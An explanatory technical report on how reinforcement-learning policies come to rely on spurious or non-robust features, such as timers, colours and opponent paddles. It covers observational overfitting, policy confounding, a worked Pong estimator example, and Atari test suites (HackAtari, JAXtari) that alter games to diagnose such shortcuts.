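# Removing spurious and non-robust features from reinforcement-learning policies by changing environments or state representations

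## Policies, features and what counts as the same task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, a function that maps what the agent observes to an action and is usually a neural network. People judge a policy mostly by its score, but a high score doesn't show how the policy achieves it. Several rules can pick the same actions throughout training, and some of them depend on things irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of a wall or the time on a clock. A policy that follows such a rule may fail if the wall changes colour or the clock disappears. One family of remedies keeps the task the same but changes either the training environment or how its state is represented to the policy.

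Whether these remedies work depends a good deal on what the words in that description mean, "the task" above all.

### Decision processes and observations

The Atari 2600 game Freeway is simple enough to serve as an example. The player steers a chicken across a highway by moving up, moving down or standing still. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back and stuns it for a few seconds. Each completed crossing earns a point.

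The usual mathematical description of such a game is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$ (where the chicken and all the cars are, how fast each car moves, how much time remains), a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, a distribution $p(s_0)$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ assigns a probability to each action, and its return is the discounted reward it can expect to collect:

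$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

Training is a search for a policy with a high return.

The policy rarely receives the state itself, because an observation function $\phi$ first turns the state into an observation. For Atari games, the observation is normally a stack of the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The images are stacked because a single one shows where a car is but not how fast it is moving. The state may also go through further processing before it reaches the part of the policy that chooses actions. The state representation is the form in which it arrives there (pixels, masks, object coordinates, learned vectors).

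Many environments come in more than one version. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "context" for a setting that stays fixed during an episode and determines the level, or specific instance of the environment. The context can change the starting state, the dynamics (how the environment moves from one state to the next), the observation function or the reward. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. These counts differ partly because redrawing a scene takes less work than rebuilding a simulator.

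### Spurious features, and two senses of "non-robust"

A feature is any quantity that one can compute from an observation. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, split the observation into two parts:

$$\phi_\theta(s)=h\big(f(s),\,g_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here $f$ represents what stays the same in every level, $g_\theta$ represents what varies with the level $\theta$, and $h$ combines them into one image. In Freeway, $f$ would give the positions of the chicken and the cars, and $g_\theta$ would give the paint on the cars. However, $g_\theta$ can be perfectly informative during training. Song and colleagues trained a policy on Sonic the Hedgehog, where reward came from moving to the right, and showed it only the scoreboard and timer. It still reached the reward at which they normally stopped training, because the timer advances as the policy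 progresses through the level.

The timer is a spurious feature because it predicts good actions in training only through a correlation that the task does not guarantee. If every fast car in Freeway were orange, for example, color would also be a spurious feature. A policy could then learn to avoid orange cars instead of fast ones, and we couldn't tell from its score. Such a decision rule is called a shortcut. Shortcuts arise because training reinforces reliance on any feature that predicts reward.

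The literature uses "non-robust" in two senses. In the broad sense, a feature is non-robust if it is useful in training but a small or task-irrelevant change destroys its usefulness. Examples are the orange paint, a background texture and the position of an opponent, all of which a person can name. The narrower sense comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which studied image classifiers and used the term for patterns that people cannot see.

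Their definitions are exact. Take images $x$ with labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and a feature $f$ scaled to mean zero and unit variance. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]\geq\rho$ for some positive $\rho$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\geq\gamma$$

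for some positive $\gamma$. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second even at $\gamma=0$, which means that an adversary can turn the correlation against the classifier.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class for each training image, altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. The new labels look wrong to a person. A classifier trained on these images still did well on the unaltered test set, and it could have learned the right associations only from the perturbations.

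Later work has qualified this. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these patterns were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone, and concludes that they are not real features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which add or remove no feature of the data and exploit a weakness specific to one set of network weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such bugs in a footnote. The distinction matters for repair because, when a failure is a bug of this kind, the training data contain no offending feature to remove.

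Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, applied the narrow sense to reinforcement learning. This required a new definition, because a policy isn't given the correct action for each state, and a perturbation that changes its action may do no harm. Korkmaz therefore measured harm by the return. A direction $v$ in the space of observations is a high-sensitivity direction if a small shift along $v$ greatly lowers the return while a shift of the same size in a random direction hardly affects it. In Atari games, such directions correlated strongly across states and in several cases across games, even for policies trained on deliberately perturbed inputs (adversarial training). Korkmaz interprets this as support for the view that the training environments contain non-robust features. The evidence is indirect, because the policies share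 weaknesses and a shared feature is one possible explanation for them.

People can easily treat the two senses as one, because training for score alone does nothing to stop a network from relying on either kind of feature. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, call the non-robust features of image classifiers analogous to features that fail to carry over between environments. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, cite Ilyas and colleagues as evidence of superficial shortcuts, alongside studies of cues that anyone can readily identify.

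Spurious and non-robust features fail under different conditions. The non-robust patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe still work on new images from the same source and fail only when someone deliberately perturbs the image. A policy that relies on orange paint, a spurious cue, fails as soon as the next level has different cars, even without an adversary. Researchers can also check for a cue they can name with an intervention test, in which they repaint the cars and see whether the trained policy behaves differently. They can't do this for a pattern nobody can see, because there is no object to repaint. A method's success at removing one kind of feature is therefore poor evidence that it will remove the other.

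### What leaves the task unchanged

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives reasons to distinguish a task from its reward function, so sharing a reward function may not be enough to make two tasks the same. In the paper, a designer first has a task in mind and then writes a reward to convey it. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The paper proves that each of these three types includes tasks that no standard reward function can express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the simple example of "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both optimal, then any policy that mixes the two is also optimal, even though the mixture violates the instruction.

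The most useful formal criterion is Irpan and Song's principle of unchanged optimality, which requires a single policy to be optimal in every version of the environment, in both training and testing. New wall textures satisfy the principle because the best action stays the same. A hidden change of gravity in a simulated robot violates it. If the policy receives only the positions and velocities of the joints at one moment, it cannot distinguish strong gravity from weak, even though the optimal actions differ. Adding the gravity setting to the observation restores the principle, and giving the policy a memory of recent steps may also restore it.

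The principle is not enough by itself. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent must collect a coin that normally lies at the far end of the level. As long as the coin is there, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are different goals with the same optimal policy. A change therefore has to meet two conditions. First, it must be task-preserving, meaning that the intended goal and what counts as success stay the same. Second, a single policy, working from the observations it gets, should be able to do as well as possible both before and after the change. Otherwise, a drop in score may reflect missing information rather than reliance on a bad cue.

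| Change | What it alters | Same goal? | Can one policy be best before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolouring objects | Observation function | Yes | Yes, unless colour carried information needed to act |
| Hiding an object | Observation function | Yes | Only if the policy can do without the object or infer it |
| Freezing an object | Transitions | Usually | Yes, if the observations reveal that it stands still |
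| Moving the goal to a random place | Starting state | Yes, if the goal is the object and not the place | Yes, if the observations show where it is |
| Adding a reward term | Reward function | No, with one exception | Not in general |

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) makes many such changes by overwriting the memory of Atari games while they run. In Freeway, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Other cells control movement, so the same method can stop the traffic. Changing the cars' colour clearly doesn't change the task. Stopping them changes the dynamics and makes crossing trivial, but the chicken still has to get across, and a policy that watches for gaps will succeed. If the cars kept moving but were invisible, the goal would be the same, but no policy could dodge them because they would be missing from its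 observations. Hiding the opponent in Pong, by contrast, does little harm to a policy that tracks the ball.

Removing an object from a game can change the task, depending on how the task is defined. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her, and she earns points for punching them as well as for reaching the joey. Delfosse and colleagues disabled the monkeys and the falling coconuts. Human players' average score rose from about 2,300 to 12,200. Policies trained on the original game fell from about 1,800 to zero, and new policies trained on the safe version also scored zero. The reward function was formally the same, but players could no longer earn points by punching monkeys. The change preserves the task if the aim is to rescue the joey, but the best way to score points may well have changed.

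In such cases, Blüml and colleagues count a variation as a simplification if human scores hold steady or rise, so that a policy's failure on it cannot be explained by added difficulty. They had 128 people each practise one of 15 games, then play the original followed by a variation. The test is sensible, but people played the variation last, so practice may explain part of a rise. A steady score also shows only that the game got no harder, not that its goal stayed the same. The test can also rule out a variation as a simplification. In the earlier and much smaller user study by Delfosse and colleagues, human scores in Boxing fell from 0.6 to −12.8 when the player could punch with only one arm, though the spread was very wide.

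An added reward term generally changes the task. In Freeway, for example, a bonus for every near miss would favour policies that keep the chicken in traffic. The exception is potential-based shaping, introduced by Ng and colleagues, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. Over a whole discounted run, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

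Other reward changes can still be worth making. Delfosse and colleagues suggest lowering the reward for punches in Kangaroo and raising it for reaching the joey, which they consider closer to the original game's aim. This would fix a reward that represents the task badly, which is a different problem from a policy that uses the wrong cue under a sound reward.

### Three things called a fix

Researchers use "fixing a policy" to mean three different things. They may train a new policy from scratch under changed conditions and discard the old one. They may continue training the old policy's weights under the changed conditions. Or they may edit the old policy directly, by altering weights or deleting part of its decision rule, with no further training.

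In Freeway, policies that Delfosse and colleagues trained on the original game averaged 31.4 points there and 24.6 when all the cars were black. New policies trained with black cars averaged 32.7 with black cars, so the black-car game is learnable. This does not show that the original policies could have recovered with more training, and they remain as dependent on colour as before. It also does not show that the new policies use the cars' positions and speeds as intended, since a game with uniform cars may offer its own shortcuts. Training the original policies further may leave the old rule in place beneath the new behaviour, and editing them directly may leave another route for the same information to reach them.

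A policy can earn a high return by relying on a spurious or non-robust feature. Can changing its training environments or state representation remove that reliance while the goal and the standard of success stay the same? And if the policy's behaviour improves, how can anyone establish that the reliance is gone and hasn't just shifted to another cue that nobody has yet altered?

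## How a policy comes to rely on the wrong feature

A spurious feature can mislead a policy only if it is correlated with the right action during training. Sometimes the environment causes this correlation. In CoinRun, for example, an agent can learn to run right and ignore the coin, because the coin is always at the right end of the training levels. Sometimes the agent's own behaviour causes it. An agent that always takes the same route sees only a small part of its environment, and features can be correlated there that aren't correlated elsewhere.

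### Observational overfitting

Song and colleagues studied the first case by holding a game fixed and changing only how the policy sees it. Each level is then the same decision process $\mathcal{M}$ with a different observation function, $\mathcal{M}_\theta=(\mathcal{M},\phi_\theta)$, and only the level-specific part $g_\theta$ of the observation changes. Training maximises the average return over a finite sample of levels $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$. The generalisation gap is the difference between that average and the expected return over all levels:

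$$\text{gap}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_{\theta_i}(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[R_\theta(\pi)\big]$$

A policy that ignores $g_\theta$ earns the same return in every level, so its gap is zero. Since the rules and rewards never change, any gap must come from the policy's use of $g_\theta$. Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting.

Song and colleagues first noticed this problem in Sonic, where the timer alone was enough to train a policy. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer, clouds and background textures. The background slides backwards as the character advances, so it also tracks progress. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard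 deviation of 40 between runs. The improvement is modest, perhaps because the clouds and textures were still visible. Sonic's levels also differ in layout, so it's impossible to tell from this game how much of the remaining difficulty comes from irrelevant scenery.

For a cleaner test they used the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem in which the state changes linearly and the cost is quadratic. The policy receives two scrambled copies of the state, one on top of the other:

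$$o=\begin{bmatrix}W_c\\ W_\theta\end{bmatrix}s,\qquad a=Ko$$

The matrix $W_c$ is the same in every level, while each level has its own random $W_\theta$. Both matrices preserve all the information in the state. Let $P_\star$ be the best controller for someone who could see the state directly. Then in any single level, every policy of the form

$$K_\alpha=\big[\;\alpha P_\star W_c^{\top}\quad (1-\alpha)P_\star W_\theta^{\top}\;\big]$$

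is optimal, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Only $\alpha=1$, which puts no weight on the level-specific copy, is optimal in all of them.

Training doesn't find $\alpha=1$ by itself. In a one-step version of the problem, the best action cancels the starting state. If all the weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent adds equally to the weights on both copies, because both reduce the cost equally well. Training ends with half the correction coming from each copy. A new level scrambles the second copy differently, so the half of the correction that depends on it no longer works, and the policy cancels only about half of the state. Song and colleagues prove that a gap also arises in this one-step problem when the weights start at random values. In the full problem, their experiments suggested that the gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions.

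The policy uses both copies, which are equally informative and equally easy to read. This differs from the usual account, in which a learner relies on an easy cue instead of a hard one.

Song and colleagues then built similar levels from standard simulated control tasks and trained neural networks on ten levels of each. The networks generalised reasonably well in some tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and poorly in others. Larger networks often did better, although they might be expected to memorise more. To measure memorisation directly, Song and colleagues showed networks only the level-specific part of the observation, so that there was no general rule to learn. On a version built from the linear regulator, a network with about 600,000 parameters could memorise 30 levels but not 50. One with 622,000 parameters could memorise two but not five, and one with 823,000 could not memorise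 even two. The networks that memorised fewer levels were the ones that generalise better. Song and colleagues attribute this to implicit regularisation, a tendency of some architectures to reach simpler solutions under ordinary training.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that an explicit penalty on the weights applied to $g_\theta$, the irrelevant part of the input, trivially solves the synthetic problem because that part always occupies the same input positions. In a real game, relevant and irrelevant objects move around the screen, so no fixed set of weights corresponds to either. Song and colleagues also trained 16 image networks on 100 levels of CoinRun. All scored 9 or 10 in training, but their scores on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. These gaps have more than one cause, because CoinRun's levels differ in layout as well as appearance.

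### Policy confounding

In Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, the level determines the irrelevant part of the observation. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, describe correlations that don't exist in any level until the agent starts to behave in a regular way. They call this policy confounding. In statistics, a confounder is a common cause that makes two variables correlate, and here the common cause is the policy.

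The main example is a small gridworld called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent starts at the left, where it sees a green or purple signal, and has to walk to the right and enter the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong goal and −0.1 for every step. The signal appears only at the start, but the policy receives a stack of past observations, so the signal is still in its input when the agent has to choose a goal.

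Early in training, the agent wanders and can reach any given cell after either signal, so the reward for entering a goal depends on both the agent's location and the signal. Later, the agent settles into two routes, an upper one after green and a lower one after purple. Other routes are just as short, but the policy gains nothing by varying its routes once it has found two good ones. From then on, every visit to the upper route follows a green signal. Location now predicts the reward perfectly, so the policy can ignore the signal after its first move.

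Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower rows. An agent that saw green may now end up on the purple route, and it heads for the purple goal. The ice changes the dynamics, but its only purpose is to push the agent onto paths that were already possible in the original maze. Suau and colleagues call the ability to cope with such paths out-of-trajectory generalisation.

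To define the problem exactly, they treat a state representation $\Phi$ as a choice of which observed variables to keep. A policy $\pi$ confounds $\Phi$ if, for some states and actions,

$$R^{\pi}\big(\Phi(s_t),a_t\big)\neq R^{\pi}\big(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)),a_t\big)$$

or

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})\mid\Phi(s_t),a_t\big)\neq \Pr{}^{\pi}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})\mid \mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)),a_t\big)$$

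The left side of each line covers only the states that the agent visits under $\pi$. The "do" on the right stands for an intervention that sets the kept variables to their values and considers every state that shares those values, visited or not. Suppose $\Phi$ keeps only the location, and the agent is at the green goal. Under the settled policy, the reward there is always $+1$, since the agent goes there only after a green signal. If someone placed the agent there instead, the reward could be $+1$ or $-1$. The two sides differ, so the policy confounds the representation.

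To check whether this explained the failures, Suau and colleagues switched the signal in the stack of past observations from green to purple and measured how much the policy's action probabilities changed at each cell. At the start of training, the switch made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it mattered a lot at the top right of the maze, just before the goals. By 100,000 steps, it mattered only at the starting cell. The policy had learned to use the right feature at the point of decision, then stopped using it as training continued. Over the same period, its return on the icy maze rose and then fell, while its return on the original maze stayed high.

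The shortcut in this maze leaves out information the task needs, but policy confounding can also make a policy use information the task doesn't need. If an agent always starts in the same cell and takes the same actions, the number of elapsed steps determines its location, so the policy can rely on the step count instead of the location itself. Suau and colleagues interpret the Sonic timer this way. The timer correlates with progress only because the agent plays in much the same way every time.

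Some recent evidence suggests that agents outside gridworlds also learn shortcuts as they get better at a task. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on questions in which an irrelevant tag accompanied the use of web search. After training, adding the tag to maths problems raised the rate of needless searches by up to 39 percentage points. Tags that accompanied the use of Python had no comparable effect on factual questions, and the agents had made little progress on the maths tasks that called for Python.

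### Training changes that reduce policy confounding

If an agent relies on the wrong feature because it sees too narrow a range of situations, widening that range may help. Suau and colleagues compared two common algorithms in three gridworlds. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains only on fresh data from the current policy, while a deep Q-network (DQN) also trains on a buffer of older experience, much of it from earlier and less settled policies. PPO's return on altered versions of the gridworlds fell as its policy settled, but DQN stayed optimal on both the original and altered versions long after it had converged.

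The buffer has to be large enough, though. DQN coped with the ice when the buffer held the last 100,000 experiences, but its return on the icy maze fell when the buffer held only the last 10,000, because recent, nearly identical runs had pushed out the varied early ones. DQN generalised even with the small buffer when it acted at random 10% of the time. For PPO, replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze.

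Random actions also helped in a second gridworld but failed in the third, Key2Door, where the agent must collect a key near one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other end. The agent always starts near the key during training, so a policy can use its position near the door as a sign that it already has the key. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) reports that even an agent moving completely at random has the key on 83% of its visits to the cell beside the door. This may explain why random actions aren't enough, since much of the confounding comes from the corridor's layout and the starting position, which random actions don't change.

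The same paper proposes a different remedy, which adjusts how much the policy learns from each experience. Policy-gradient methods make actions more likely in proportion to some measure of how well they turned out. One such measure is the action value $Q(s,a)$, the return to be expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Another is the advantage, which subtracts the average value $V$ of the situation. If the representation $\Phi$ ignores the key, $V$ averages over states with and without it:

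$$A_\Phi(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(\Phi(s))$$

Suau shows that this difference contains the factor $1-P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))$, where $P$ is the probability of that state and action among all those that look the same under $\Phi$. Common cases therefore count for less than rare ones.

In the cell beside the door, moving right has an action value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the policy. Training on these values strengthens "move right" every time the agent has the key and changes nothing on the rare occasions when it doesn't. The corresponding advantages are 0.305 and −0.695 under a random policy, and 0.006 and −0.994 under a policy that picks the best action 90% of the time. With the second pair of advantages, the usual success with the key has almost no effect on the policy, while a single attempt to open the door without the key has a large one.

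In all three gridworlds, PPO trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered versions, while PPO trained on action values did poorly in the altered ones. This seems to contradict the earlier failures, because PPO uses advantages by default. Suau attributes those failures to most implementations rescaling the advantages in each batch before updating the network, which removes the useful differences in size. Turning rescaling back on made PPO fail again in Key2Door. Larger batches, which are more likely to include the rare cases, helped in two of the gridworlds but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

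Suau notes that none of this guarantees a sound representation. He and his colleagues designed the three gridworlds specifically to expose the problem, and he draws no conclusions about more complex environments. The advantage also can't correct for a case that never occurs, such as reaching the door without the key, because there is no experience of it to give more weight to.

Wider experience within a level can also weaken some of the correlations that come with it. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a cross-shaped world with four training levels. In each level, the agent starts at a different tip of the cross, against a different background colour, and must move to the centre. Each colour goes with exactly one action along the best paths, so a policy could learn the four colours and ignore the agent's position.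 If the agent also visits the other tips within each level, every action is the best one somewhere under every colour, and the correlation disappears. The paper's method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration. It improved performance on unseen levels in several benchmarks.

But exploration can't do this for every spurious feature. In Song and colleagues' linear problem, the level-specific copy encodes the full state wherever the agent goes, so it would look reliable however many states the agent visited in the same level. The agent would have to visit other levels to learn that the copy is unreliable.

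### A worked example with a ball and a paddle

In Pong, a computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, and trained agents have come to rely on that paddle. A small calculation, original to this report and using invented numbers, illustrates why they might do so and the drawback of preventing this.

Let the ball's vertical position $b$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the policy only has to estimate $b$. Its inputs are a noisy observation of the ball, $x=b+\varepsilon$, and the position of the opponent's paddle, $z=b+\eta$. The noise terms $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ have variances 0.04 and 0.01, and are independent of each other and of $b$. The paddle is the less noisy signal, which could happen if the ball is small and hard to locate.

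The least-squares estimate $\hat b=w_x x+w_z z$ weights each signal by its precision, which is 1 divided by its noise variance. The ball has precision 25, the paddle has 100, and the prior variance of $b$ adds 1, for a total of 126:

$$w_x=\frac{25}{126}\approx0.20,\qquad w_z=\frac{100}{126}\approx0.79,\qquad \text{error}=\frac{1}{126}\approx0.008$$

In the original game, this estimate has the lowest mean squared error of any linear combination of the two signals.

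Now freeze the paddle at 0 and leave the weights alone. The estimate becomes $0.20x$, and the error is

$$(1-w_x)^2+0.04\,w_x^2\approx0.643+0.002\approx0.644$$

This is about 81 times the original error, even though the ball is as visible as before. If the paddle moved at random instead, with its usual variance, the error would be 1.28. An estimator that always guessed 0 would do better, with an error of 1.

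One repair is decorrelation. Suppose that in a fraction $p$ of training cases the paddle moves independently of the ball, with its variance unchanged at 1.01. The average covariance between paddle and ball falls from 1 to $1-p$, and the new weights solve

$$\begin{bmatrix}1.04 & 1-p\\ 1-p & 1.01\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}w_x\\ w_z\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1\\ 1-p\end{bmatrix}$$

With $p=0.1$, this gives $w_x=0.2/0.2404\approx0.83$ and $w_z=0.036/0.2404\approx0.15$. The other repair, pruning, deletes the paddle from the input. The weight on the ball is then $1/1.04\approx0.96$, and the error is $0.04/1.04\approx0.038$ whatever the paddle does.

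| Training | Weight on ball | Weight on paddle | Error, original game | Error, paddle frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game only | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.008 | 0.644 |
| Paddle independent in 1% of cases | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.011 | 0.337 |
| Paddle independent in 10% of cases | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| Paddle independent in 50% of cases | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| Paddle deleted | 0.96 | none | 0.038 | 0.038 |

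Breaking the link in one case out of ten removes more than 90% of the frozen-paddle error. Some reliance remains because the paddle still carries information in the other nine cases, so the best estimate still uses it. The weight on the paddle reaches zero only when the link is broken in every case.

Both repairs also make the policy worse at the original game. The paddle was statistically the better signal, so a policy that stops using it has to rely on a noisier view of the ball. Its error in the original game rises from 0.008 to 0.028 with 10% decorrelation and to 0.038 with deletion. A lower score on the original game therefore doesn't mean that a repair has failed, and a training score can't reveal that a policy relies on the paddle, because that policy scores best. The increase in error depends on how accurately the policy observes the ball, and would be zero if it observed the ball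 perfectly.

Experiments with trained agents have used the same two methods. One test environment in *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) holds a spurious state variable at zero throughout, much like the frozen paddle. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a pole-balancing task with four real state variables and eight spurious ones that correlate with the best action in training but become noise in testing. The proposed agent receives only the four real variables. As with deleting the paddle, this works because someone already knew which inputs to leave out.

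## Finding out which features a trained policy uses

To fix a policy by deleting an input or breaking its link with the right action, researchers first need to know which input is at fault. They can't tell from the training score or from the network's weights, which carry no labels. If they delete the wrong input, the shortcut stays in place and the policy may lose something it needs.

Researchers have three main ways to find out what a trained policy relies on.

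| Method | What it requires | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention test | A trained policy, an environment that someone can edit, and a guess about the feature | The change in score when the feature changes |
| Attribution | Access to the network's weights, and a sample of observations | A map of the objects that raise or lower one of the network's outputs |
| Sensitivity analysis | Access to the network's weights, and the observations from a run of the policy | The pattern of small pixel changes that most easily alters the policy's choices |

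### Changing the game and watching the score

In an intervention test, the policy trains on the normal game and then plays an altered version without further training. The hard part is changing only one thing in the game. HackAtari alters Atari games by overwriting their memory, because researchers can't directly edit the proprietary source code.

The overwriting can depend on what is happening in the game. Blüml and colleagues describe a Pong variation called LazyEnemy, which reads the cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the program replaces the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent's paddle stands still until the agent returns the ball. Everything else runs as before, at almost the same speed.

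By May 2025, HackAtari had more than 224 variations of more than 33 games. Some only change colours, and others make the game easier. In Frostbite, for example, the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, and one variation lines the blocks up and stops them. A Space Invaders variation moves the player's shields sideways by one pixel, which people often don't notice.

Blüml and colleagues prefer variations that simplify a game, because added difficulty can't explain an agent's failure on them. To check that people don't find the variations harder, they recruited players through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The players were 18 to 73 years old, with a mean age of 33. Each practiced for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and the variation for 15. The researchers avoided professional gamers, who might do well on any new game and so show little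 about how people adapt a newly learned skill.

The paper by Blüml and colleagues reports that 160 people finished the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but its main text also gives the number of participants as 134. Either number means about nine people per game, which is enough to detect a collapse in human scores but not a small decline. The paper had not been revised since its original version of 27 May 2025 when its public record was last checked in January 2026.

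### How far the scores fell

Blüml and colleagues tested policies trained with DQN, two of its descendants (C51 and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA. They also tested object-based agents, which receive either a description of the objects on the screen or an image with the background masked out. All the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game. The tests covered 17 games, or 12 for C51, with one to four variations of each. The paper gives the total as 30 variations in one place and 32 in another.

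To compare games with very different scoring systems, the researchers first subtracted the score of an agent that acts at random from the policy's score. Writing $M$ for the result, they calculated the relative change from the original game to the modified one:

$$PC=\frac{M_{\text{mod}}-M_{\text{org}}}{|M_{\text{org}}|}$$

The random agent's score has to come from the same version of the game, because an easier game may also give random play more points. A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means the policy does no better than random play in the modified game. In the earlier Freeway experiment, black cars reduced the average score from 31.4 to 24.6. If random play scores about zero in both versions, the change is −6.8/31.4, or about −0.22.

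Every type of agent did worse on the variations overall. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 variations in the human study, yet its average across all the variations stayed above that of expert human players. Both can be true because a policy that scores four times as much as an expert can lose half its performance and still score twice as much. A high score on a modified game is therefore weak evidence that the policy doesn't rely on the modified feature. To test for that reliance, one has to compare the policy's score on the modified game with its own score on the original.

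Blüml and colleagues chose those 15 variations from among the ones on which most agents had done badly, so the figure of 10 out of 15 shouldn't be taken as a general failure rate. It shows that policies can fail badly on games that people find no harder, but not how often a randomly chosen simplification would cause such a failure.

Object-based agents generally lost less performance. SCoBots, which choose actions by applying human-readable rules to object properties, had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. Blüml and colleagues conclude that an agent's architecture affects its ability to adapt more than its learning algorithm does. DQN, C51, i-DQN and PPO all used the same standard image network and all lost performance, which fits that conclusion. IMPALA is harder to interpret because it combined a different algorithm with a more complex network.

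### What a change in score can establish

A drop in score shows that the change affected the policy, but not which rule the policy was following. In Freeway with stopped cars, the policy receives four stacked images in which every car stays in the same place, which never happens in the original game. The policy may have learned to wait for a car to pass and now waits forever, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted the network in a way that has little to do with any rule about cars. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations. Blüml and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence of shortcuts, which seems likely for many variations.

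As a control, a researcher can make an equally visible change to something the policy has no reason to use, such as the colour of the score display. If that causes a similar drop, the policy is probably fragile in general, and removing the cars' colours or movements from its input may not help much.

A small drop in score can also mislead. In Sonic, both the timer and the sliding background track the player's progress. A policy that uses both might keep most of its score when the researcher hides the timer, because the background supplies the same information. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't use the timer. Hiding each cue separately and then both together would reveal the mistake, but only if the researcher had already thought of the background.

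The score is also a coarse measure of behaviour, because a policy may change many actions without losing points or lose the game by changing one. Measuring changes in action probabilities, as Suau and colleagues did in the Frozen T-Maze, avoids this problem and can show where on a route the policy uses a cue.

### Rewriting the games

HackAtari can change only what the game keeps in memory. Kangaroo doesn't store the positions of its ladders there, so HackAtari can't move them to test whether a trained policy climbs where it sees a ladder or where the ladders were during training.

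*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds et al., 2026) removed this restriction by rewriting the games from scratch. Its versions of 45 Atari games run on graphics processors, and researchers can edit the code directly. In Kangaroo, for example, they can centre the ladders, mirror their positions or add a fourth. They can also replace the ladders with ropes, which tests whether a policy depends on the ladders' appearance without changing their position.

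Modifications can be internal or post-step. An internal modification replaces part of the game's code before play begins, such as the routine that controls the monkeys in Kangaroo. A post-step modification lets the game advance one step and then changes the result, for example by erasing any monkey that has appeared. Researchers can also combine modifications. One Freeway option replaces the chicken with a frog and the cars with bicycles, and recolours the lanes and the score. If a policy fails on this combination, researchers can test each change separately to find the one responsible.

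The rewritten games aren't exact copies and may differ slightly from the originals in timing and collisions. To check them, Delfosse and colleagues used language models to extract the rules from the original manuals and compare them with the new code, then had people play the two versions side by side. They acknowledge that trained policies are too brittle to transfer directly between simulators, so JAXtari can't be used to diagnose a policy already trained on the original Atari games. It can show what the same kind of training tends to produce, and Delfosse and colleagues report that policies learn the same shortcuts in both versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

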